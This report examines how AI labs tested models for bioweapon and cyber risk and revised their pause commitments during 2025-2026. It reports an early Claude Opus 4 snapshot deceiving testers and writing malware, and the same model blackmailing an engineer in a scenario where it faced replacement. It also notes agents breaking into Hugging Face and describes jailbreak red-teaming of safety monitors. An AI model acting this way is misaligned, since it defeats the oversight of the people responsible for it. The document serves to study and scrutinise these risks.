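To prepare for the decision, one internal team ran the tests and another criticised the first team's report. They combined the highest scores that any version of the model achieved during training. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive then chose the stricter ASL-3 standard for Opus 4 and the ordinary ASL-2 standard for Sonnet 4. The American and British government institutes also tested Opus 4 before release.

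The decision on Sonnet 4 is harder to reconcile with the rule. Its two virology scores fell between the two thresholds, where Anthropic says a model needs further evaluation. Its planning score came from an earlier version, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. The company planned more tests but didn't expect them to change its conclusion. That may well have been right, since Deloitte found Sonnet 4 about as capable as its predecessor. But "sufficiently far below" is a judgement, and Anthropic counted uncertainty against the other model but not against Sonnet 4.

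### The safeguards Anthropic switched on

Anthropic had decided to use ASL-3 for its next top model before it had the test results. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already shown some improvement on weapons-related tasks. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic says it moved early because it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected to need practice running them.

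The most important new safeguard was a set of safety classifiers. Anthropic listed prohibited, clearly acceptable and borderline uses, then trained the classifiers on model-generated conversations of each kind. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. When Anthropic repeated its tests of simple harmful requests with the classifiers on, they blocked every harmful answer about biology.

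Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks and did not try to block every dangerous fact. The experts it consulted thought that making such a weapon takes many difficult steps over a long period, so an attacker would have to keep coming back for help. Its main concern was jailbreaks it calls "highly effective", which draw out detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field. It paid outside researchers to look for them, and they found a few that might have worked. Anthropic said it had identified fixes, and it aimed to respond to later discoveries within days or weeks. Slower, more powerful classifiers check past conversations for anything the first set missed.

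ASL-3 also required better protection for the model's weights. Anthropic limited how much data could leave its systems at once and required two people to approve some kinds of access. These measures were meant to protect against criminals and other non-state attackers.

The company called all this provisional. It was still studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and said it might return the model to the ordinary safeguards if the answer was no.

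### Apollo's advice against deployment

Anthropic received a much blunter warning about the same model, concerning deception. It had hired Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, to examine an early snapshot (a copy saved partway through training). Apollo found that the snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes stuck to its lies when questioned. The snapshot also tried to write self-spreading malware, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, all to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo doubted that any of this would have worked in practice, but still advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally".

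Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and traced much of it to the early snapshots' tendency to obey almost any system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. When told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, one snapshot searched for weapons-grade nuclear material in a simulated environment. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so an overly obedient model would do badly on them.

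Anthropic then discovered that it had accidentally omitted the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts from training. It restored the data, but it didn't think the omission was the whole cause, so it also changed its training in several other ways. In one set of tests, a system prompt told Claude to help sell sham medical products through a health advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied much less often, at the same rate as earlier Claude models.

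Anthropic released the final model without rerunning Apollo's tests, the obvious way to check whether the fixes had worked. Instead, it inferred from its own audits of similar situations that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. The release didn't strictly go against Apollo's advice, which was about a different version.

Some of the behaviour remained. In one fictional scenario, Opus 4 learned from company emails that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as sharing its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the only alternative was to accept being replaced. When the model believed it had already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it usually continued. Anthropic began correcting this only very late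 in training, and relied on its security to stop any real attempt.

Anthropic concluded that none of this amounted to a major new risk, because the model showed no consistent hidden goals, generally preferred to behave safely and was bad at subtle sabotage. The company based its decision on its overall judgement. Its scaling policy required tests on weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities, but had no equivalent of the "cannot rule out" standard for deception.

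### ChatGPT agent: 179 reports and seven universal attacks

OpenAI applied its own version of the rule two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent on July 17, 2025. The agent could research a question across many websites, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the company's definition of High capability in biology, but OpenAI applied the High safeguards. OpenAI's Boaz Barak, quoted in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, said this was the first model the company had classified as High for biological risk.

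OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor, but together they could move a model past it. This was a better way to reason than comparing each version of GPT-2 with the one before it, as OpenAI had done.

The improvement over o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, was small. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found the two about equal except on tasks that required gathering information from many sources. On ten very hard questions of this kind, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5, but SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the agent. Seven experts who used a version that did not refuse requests thought it could reduce days of research to minutes. They also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of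 dollars.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse to help with weapons and added two automated monitors. The first is a fast classifier that flags conversations about biology. The second is a reasoning model that checks whether the answers in those conversations are safe to show. On a deliberately difficult test set, the second monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material.

OpenAI then asked 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety to get past these safeguards. They filed 179 reports and judged the agent's answers unsafe in 110 of them. They judged the other 69 safe but worth reviewing, including 25 in which the agent had been too cautious with harmless questions.

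Of the 179 reports, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. For each of the 16, OpenAI either fixed the product before launch or decided on review, also before launch, that the content was allowed. It didn't disclose how many it resolved each way or what the limits were. Without the limits, outsiders can't tell whether the testers were too strict in judging 110 reports unsafe or the limits were too loose.

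UK AISI had a better chance of getting past the safeguards than any ordinary attacker, because OpenAI gave it models with some guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the monitoring model's private reasoning. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the institute could test others separately. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, starting with o3, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and promised to send the institute the updated system for further testing.

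FAR.AI, a research group that tests AI safeguards, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three weaknesses that each got past some of the defences. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure. It still thought the agent was harder to jailbreak on biology than other models it had tested in a similar way.

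AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique published the following week, identified the main gap in this evidence. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how hard it would be to find another hole after OpenAI closed the ones testers had found. The forum version of *ChatGPT Agent* added that OpenAI hadn't stated whether its High security controls were in place. OpenAI accepted that somebody might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch, but expected to have time to respond because an attacker would need weeks or months of help. It pointed to a trial of its enforcement system in which staff reviewed and banned every tester active over two days.

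OpenAI also tested the protected version of ChatGPT agent on people with technical backgrounds outside biology. They took one-hour quizzes about two biological agents, with and without the product.

| Quiz | Average score without the agent | Average score with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First biological agent | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Second biological agent | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, and found none. This is some evidence that the safeguards worked, but it doesn't indicate what the model could do without them, which is what determines whether it meets the High threshold.

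### gpt-oss and the release nobody can undo

Both decisions relied on safeguards that the company controlled. On August 5, 2025, 19 days after launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger runs on a single high-end processor and the smaller on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

OpenAI could not recall the weights once they were public, so before release it tried to find out what an attacker could do with the model by acting as one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) called this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. They applied the method only to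 the larger model.

They began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser well and fed it specialist data. Early experiments showed it was weakest at spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3 insert errors into real procedures and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions, where players break into a test system to retrieve hidden text.

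OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered gpt-oss reached High and whether it would give attackers more than they could already download. To answer the first question, it compared the model with o3, because it had already judged o3 to be below High. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. On professional-level hacking challenges it scored three percentage points below o3, and no model could complete a simulated attack on a whole network, even with hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

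The margin was thin for an irreversible decision. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had described its previous models as on the cusp of High in biology and had treated a slightly better one as High to be safe. In SecureBio's automated tests, the altered gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on average, though SecureBio judged it less reliable and thorough. OpenAI could reasonably place the High threshold between gpt-oss and the slightly better model. But it had based that threshold on a series of small gains it couldn't measure precisely, and it had applied its more cautious reading to the product it could still patch or withdraw.

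For the second question, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. SecureBio had found the altered gpt-oss generally better than DeepSeek's R1, the strongest open model when the work began. Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2 came out partway through, so OpenAI tested them itself. On most of its biology tests, at least one open model already came close to gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what people could do with open models.

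Wallace and colleagues noted that this comparison was biased against gpt-oss. They had given their own model harmful training and a web browser but tested its rivals mostly as downloaded, so they probably overstated its lead. The comparison also depended on timing. Outside testers had placed the model ahead of its competitors, but after two rival releases within a few weeks, OpenAI could call it ordinary.

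OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked most urgent. As a result, OpenAI added training data and built a new test from unpublished laboratory procedures. It turned down a request to apply stronger supporting software across all the tests because it expected little gain.

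The worst-case test still clearly improved on earlier practice. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little because anyone can remove the refusals. But the result is a lower bound, like OpenAI's other capability estimates, and the company can't withdraw an open model if the estimate proves too low.

### The price of acting on doubt

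The best argument for the "cannot rule out" rule is that proof takes time and a missed danger could kill a great many people. Anthropic found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. Few companies were running the trials that might have supplied proof. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies that July, listed such a trial only for Anthropic. A company that waited for firm evidence might never have gathered any. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence.

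If the model turns out to be harmless, the precautions will have restricted its users unnecessarily. On OpenAI's difficult test set, about 35% of the conversations that its second monitor flagged as dangerous were acceptable. The rate in ordinary use would be different, but OpenAI admitted that it had chosen to catch more dangerous requests even though this meant blocking some safe ones. Biologists are the most affected. Both companies planned exemptions for vetted researchers, which grew into larger verification programmes in 2026.

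A subtler drawback of the rule is that a lab can act responsibly without ever determining whether its model crosses the risk threshold. Anthropic's chief scientist told TIME that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists make biological weapons, while the company formally said it hadn't determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI set a date for deciding. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking, part of its next main model, the same precautionary treatment, and Google adopted similar reasoning in 2026. Once the safeguards are running, a lab has less reason to pay for a larger trial that might show they are unnecessary, or that the danger is worse than it thought.

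More testing of the same kind might not settle the question either. Three weeks after the Opus 4 launch, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether the labs' tests capture an amateur's chances of developing a biological weapon at all. Anthropic conceded that a written plan is a much weaker guide to those chances than a real attempt, which also depends on materials, persistence and laboratory skill. It was unsure how much laboratory skill matters and had funded longer studies to find out.

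The rule is also easiest to follow when it requires little sacrifice from a company. Anthropic and OpenAI responded to doubt about the biological risk of Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent by adding classifiers and still launched both products, whereas the same doubt about gpt-oss would have meant keeping the weights private.

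## April 2025 to February 2026: the labs rewrite their promises to pause

Anthropic's and OpenAI's first frameworks also required a lab to stop if it could not make a model safe enough, a harder case than Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent. Both companies rewrote that part of their rules between April 2025 and February 2026, and each company's promises now depend partly on what its rivals do.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

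Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk scored "Medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" labels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. It would now release a model rated "High" once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The change is smaller than it looks, because the old score also accounted for safeguards, but the new framework named no maximum level of remaining risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the new version, called its structure more sensible but said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

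OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It had rated GPT-4o at the low end of "Medium" for persuasion in 2024, so this category could plausibly have blocked a later model. OpenAI argued that society as a whole has to deal with AI persuasion, and that its usage rules would cover the rest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has a part to play but didn't think this excused OpenAI.

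The most disputed addition concerned competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the change, says that if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". The clause in the framework also covers a rival that develops such a system without releasing it. In principle, OpenAI could lower its safeguards because of a model that no customer had used, as long as it could rigorously confirm what the rival had done.

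OpenAI reasoned that a rival's careless release limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. If it changed its requirements, it would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they were stronger. But it did not promise to restore its old requirements if the rival later improved. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among those who responded to it.

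### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind had reserved a similar freedom two months earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company uses them, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. If a model neared a threshold and the available safeguards looked inadequate, the company might pause the model's release or further development. It required an internal body to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the general release of any model that had reached a misuse threshold. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

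Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in the same month as Google DeepMind's February revision. Meta was then best known for releasing model weights, which it could not take back. It promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios, if it could not reduce that risk. If a model would significantly help someone towards such a scenario but not be enough to complete it, Meta would keep the model in-house until safeguards reduced the risk to a moderate level.

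The word "uniquely" in Meta's framework has much the same effect as OpenAI's clause. Once a rival has released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model is no longer unique, and Meta can go ahead without announcing any change to its rules. OpenAI, which credited Meta's framework as an influence, decides which dangers are new by comparing them with a baseline, and gave 2021 as an example.

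### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic had made the firmest promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force until February 2026, committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would compare each model in training with the model that had first required the stricter ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable and that security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training until the security was in place.

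For a model already on sale, Anthropic could use quicker substitutes, such as blocking some answers or switching customers to a weaker model for one subject. If those failed, it would withdraw the model, and if it could not protect the weights, it would delete them. It expected to need such drastic steps only rarely.

Even this policy had an exception, in a footnote. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The footnote was looser than OpenAI's clause because Anthropic could lower its safeguards before the rival passed the threshold, and it did not promise to remain more careful than the rival.

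### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which quoted the interview, the board approved the change unanimously.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The effect is clearest in the rules on security. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, the old policy required, at minimum, security able to stop a hostile state from stealing its weights. The new policy recommends roughly that standard to the industry, while Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects.

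Anthropic's new policy promises a delay in two situations. TIME's summary mentioned only the one in which Anthropic judges both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. When Anthropic is ahead, it must show a strong argument that the risk is contained, which is a stricter requirement than TIME described. The table compares the two policies for a model that lacks adequate safeguards.

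| Anthropic's position | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a comparable model | Pause training or restrict release | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all rivals at the frontier have contained the risk | The same | Delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs |
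| A careless rival is close behind or ahead | The same, unless it used the footnote to lower its requirements | No promise to delay |
| It cannot tell what its rivals have | The same | Use its best judgement |

The promises in the right-hand column apply only to "highly capable" models. In February 2026, Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon might be far less capable than this definition requires. For such a model, Anthropic promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it no longer promised to pause if those protections proved inadequate.

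Anthropic admitted that it often won't know which situation it is in. Its rules treat doubt about rivals very differently from doubt about a model. In 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out a danger. The new policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and such evidence will be scarce in a close race between secretive companies.

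In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish much more about its decisions. It must disclose in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from rivals' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison with rivals, it has to describe the competition and what it has done to encourage regulation. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its safety work, which it says are "not hard commitments".

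Anthropic's new policy requires an outside expert to review a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a researcher would need to judge the risk. Reviewers may not have a financial stake in the company, and they publish their own conclusions. In other cases, Anthropic aims to get outside review but doesn't require it. The policy drops an earlier promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than the ordinary ASL-2 protections, though Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents.

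Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had disclosed that it was becoming harder to show that its models fell below a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this assessment was more subjective than it would like. The next threshold up required security against hostile states. The old promise might soon have become difficult to keep, although Anthropic did not give this as its reason for the change.

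### Revisions after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April, after questions from readers, it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of intent, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

Changes to the definitions may matter more. In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The February version covered a model that could "significantly help" a team with expert backing, while the May version covers one that can stand in for a world-leading specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds. Anthropic said the change better matched the threat it had in mind, but the new threshold also seems harder to reach.

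Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) defines a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research. A steady or slowing pace would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Since the promises to delay depend on this definition, any change to it also changes when Anthropic has to delay.

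OpenAI began a larger revision after its agents broke into Hugging Face and the company found that Astra might have reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, to connect its safeguards across training and release.

### Why a lab might promise to hold only if others do

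An invented example shows the problem these clauses are meant to solve. Labs A and B have each finished a dangerous model, and each can hold or release it. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for a lab, counting its profits, its influence and its share of any harm.

| | Lab B holds | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A releases** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

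If B holds, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding. Whatever B does, A does better by releasing, and B can reason in the same way. So both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held.

An unconditional promise by A to hold doesn't help, because B can release and get 4 while A gets nothing. Suppose instead that each lab promises to hold only if the other does. If each can immediately see and respond to what the other does, a lab that releases gets 1, because the other then releases too. Each gets 3 if neither releases, so both hold.

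This only works if A is likely enough to discover B's release in time to respond. If the probability of that is *p*, B expects 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, from cheating. That is less than the 3 it gets from holding only if *p* is more than one third. A more valuable lead requires better checking. If releasing alone were worth 10 instead of 4, *p* would have to be more than seven ninths.

Both labs have to be able to check on each other. If lab A can watch lab B but B can't watch A, A can still gain by releasing in secret. B knows this, so it has no reason to trust A's promise or to hold back itself.

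The result also depends on how much a lab fears its own model. If releasing alone is worth only 2 to a lab, because the model might cause a disaster that hurts the lab too, each lab prefers to hold as long as the other does. Without checking on B, A should then hold if it thinks B is more likely than not to hold. Labs in that position mainly need reassurance about each other, and evidence of a rival's good conduct might be enough.

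Real labs can see each other's public releases on the day they happen, but they can't easily see what a rival is training, how well it protects its weights or whether its safeguards work. Anthropic needs this information to apply its promises, which depend on what its competitors will soon develop and how well they have contained the risk. Publishing Risk Reports helps others check on Anthropic but doesn't give it this information about its competitors. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies, probably under national regulation, decide whether every frontier developer's safety arguments are good enough.

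### Whether one lab can stop alone

Critics object that a promise which lapses under competition fails when people most need it. A lab with no close rival loses little by waiting and may not need a rule to make it wait. The temptation not to pause is greatest when a careless competitor is about to launch, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause in that case. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the old pledge as meaning that if Anthropic believed it could not control its tools, "they would stop building them".

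Semafor quoted an Anthropic board member who contrasted the new, more flexible approach with being tied "to the mast". The phrase refers to Odysseus, who asked his crew to tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Critics can fairly answer that a lab under commercial pressure needs binding commitments for the same reason.

The labs reply that a company that pauses alone only lets less careful developers take the lead. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

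The reply is convincing about a long halt but much less so about a pause of a few weeks. A lab that waited two years to build adequate security while its rivals kept going might have little influence left by the end. But in August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. It also kept its largest planned run on hold and stopped many other experiments until they met stricter security rules. It did not wait for its competitors to do the same, and it still released Astra in early September.

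In 2025, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. When it later announced that Astra might be Critical, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. This partial pause kept the promise only if those controls were the safeguards OpenAI had in mind, and it had not written them into the framework beforehand.

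A lab that makes this argument also assumes that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Every lab can believe this about itself, and outsiders have few ways to check. If all the labs believe it, each has a reason to keep going, even if they would all rather stop together.

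## April to June 2026: Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to invited partners only

On April 7, 2026, six weeks after loosening its promise to pause, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not make the model generally available. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, which limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it the first model since GPT-2 that a lab had at first kept from the public entirely.

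### What the model could do

Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to attack software. The company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. The usual tests had become too easy. According to Anthropic's system card, the model solved all 35 hacking puzzles the company used from the Cybench set in each of ten tries. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a short description of each, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

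The two models differed far more in their ability to write exploits. Opus 4.6 had earlier found ways to crash Firefox 147, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had fixed the underlying flaws in the next version. Anthropic then asked its models to turn those crashes into attacks that could run their own commands and copy a secret file. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a benchmark that the system card describes as 250 trials.

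Almost all the successes relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four different bugs. The test was easier than a real attack because it left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

Anthropic also looked for zero-days, previously undiscovered flaws that a model can't have memorised. Its researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked Claude to rank each file by how likely it was to contain a bug. They then assigned separate copies of the model to the most promising files and told them little more than to find a vulnerability. Each copy read the code, ran the program to check suspected flaws and wrote a report. A final copy discarded reports of trivial problems. Anthropic says it found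 thousands of serious flaws this way, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A computer receiving data reports which stretches have arrived, and OpenBSD, when sending, keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat the value as both before the gap and after all the data already received. It would then delete the only gap on the list, try to attach a new one to the entry it had just deleted, and crash.

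Anthropic found this bug in a batch of about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a working exploit by the next morning. Skilled attackers could already find bugs by hand, but such a model is dangerous to sell openly because it makes finding them cheap and easy.

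Outside tests supported the claim of a large improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

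The simulated network had no staff defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. In another external test, the model found no new way to escape a modern, properly configured sandbox.

### A judgment outside the scaling policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, as the company states in a footnote to the system card. Under the policy, Anthropic assessed four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and automated research. It judged that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from new weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. The four risks do not include criminals using the model to break into computers.

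Anthropic restricted access based on a separate judgment about cybersecurity. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn individual flaws into building blocks and combine them into complete attacks. The company also lacked safeguards it trusted. Because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests, a classifier strict enough to stop attackers would also obstruct defenders.

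Anthropic used classifiers to monitor its partners' requests without blocking them. The classifiers covered three kinds of use: those that are almost never legitimate, such as building a computer worm; those that are sometimes legitimate but could do great harm, such as writing exploits; and those that are often legitimate, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic planned to block the first kind and much of the second in models it sold to the general public. It planned to first test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

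Anthropic also took a new precaution before it gave its own staff wide access to an early version of the model on February 24. It spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems.

Anthropic deserves credit for acting on a danger its rules had missed. But because the rules did not cover that danger, outsiders could not use them to predict the decision or hold the company to it. Anthropic said it needed much stronger safeguards before ending the restriction, but it did not specify a test result that would end it. OpenAI's framework had included cybersecurity thresholds since 2023, though OpenAI also wrote those itself and could change them.

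### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself. The others are the cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to check their own code and open-source projects.

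Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the partners' use of the model. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that they sent to the model and $125 per million that it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source groups: $2.5 million to two security projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

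Anthropic said it chose organisations whose software mattered to a great many others, but it published no scoring system. The announcement invited only open-source maintainers to apply. Hospitals, small software companies and independent researchers needed an invitation. Anthropic promised security professionals a separate verification programme, which at first eased the safeguards on its public models for them but did not include Mythos Preview.

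On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a clearer test for this group: whether a successful attack on a partner's code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

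Even so, Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and maintainers would eventually need such tools, too many for a company to choose by invitation. In October it moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a larger programme that accepts applications.

### Washington's objection

Anthropic told the US government about the model before announcing it. In the launch announcement, it mentioned "ongoing discussions" with American officials about what the model could do in attack and defence, but didn't say when they began. Anthropic also gave the model to government testers, whom it didn't name in the system card. The British institute published its own results after the launch.

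American agencies then wanted to use the model, but Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the company's refusal to allow unconditional military use. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on April 16 that the White House and Anthropic were discussing terms. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a meeting at the White House, which called it "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

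An administration official told Bloomberg on April 29 that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to roughly 70 more companies and organisations (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The expansion would have brought the total to about 120.

One concern about wider access was computing capacity. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which drew on the Wall Street Journal, reported that David Sacks, an AI adviser, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model.

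Five weeks later Anthropic announced an expansion about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. It said it had worked closely with the government in the meantime, but did not say whether officials had dropped their objection. The episode suggests that the White House could informally influence the timing of access. Later in June the government issued a legally binding order for Anthropic to suspend its next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

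Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had already gained access to Mythos, according to AllMind's news summary *Anthropic Plan to Expand Mythos Access Is Opposed by White House*. Every invited organisation has its own staff and suppliers, so inviting 50 organisations can mean keeping track of a great many people. A leak is especially damaging to this programme because it only works if attackers don't have the same model.

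### The case for a defenders' head start

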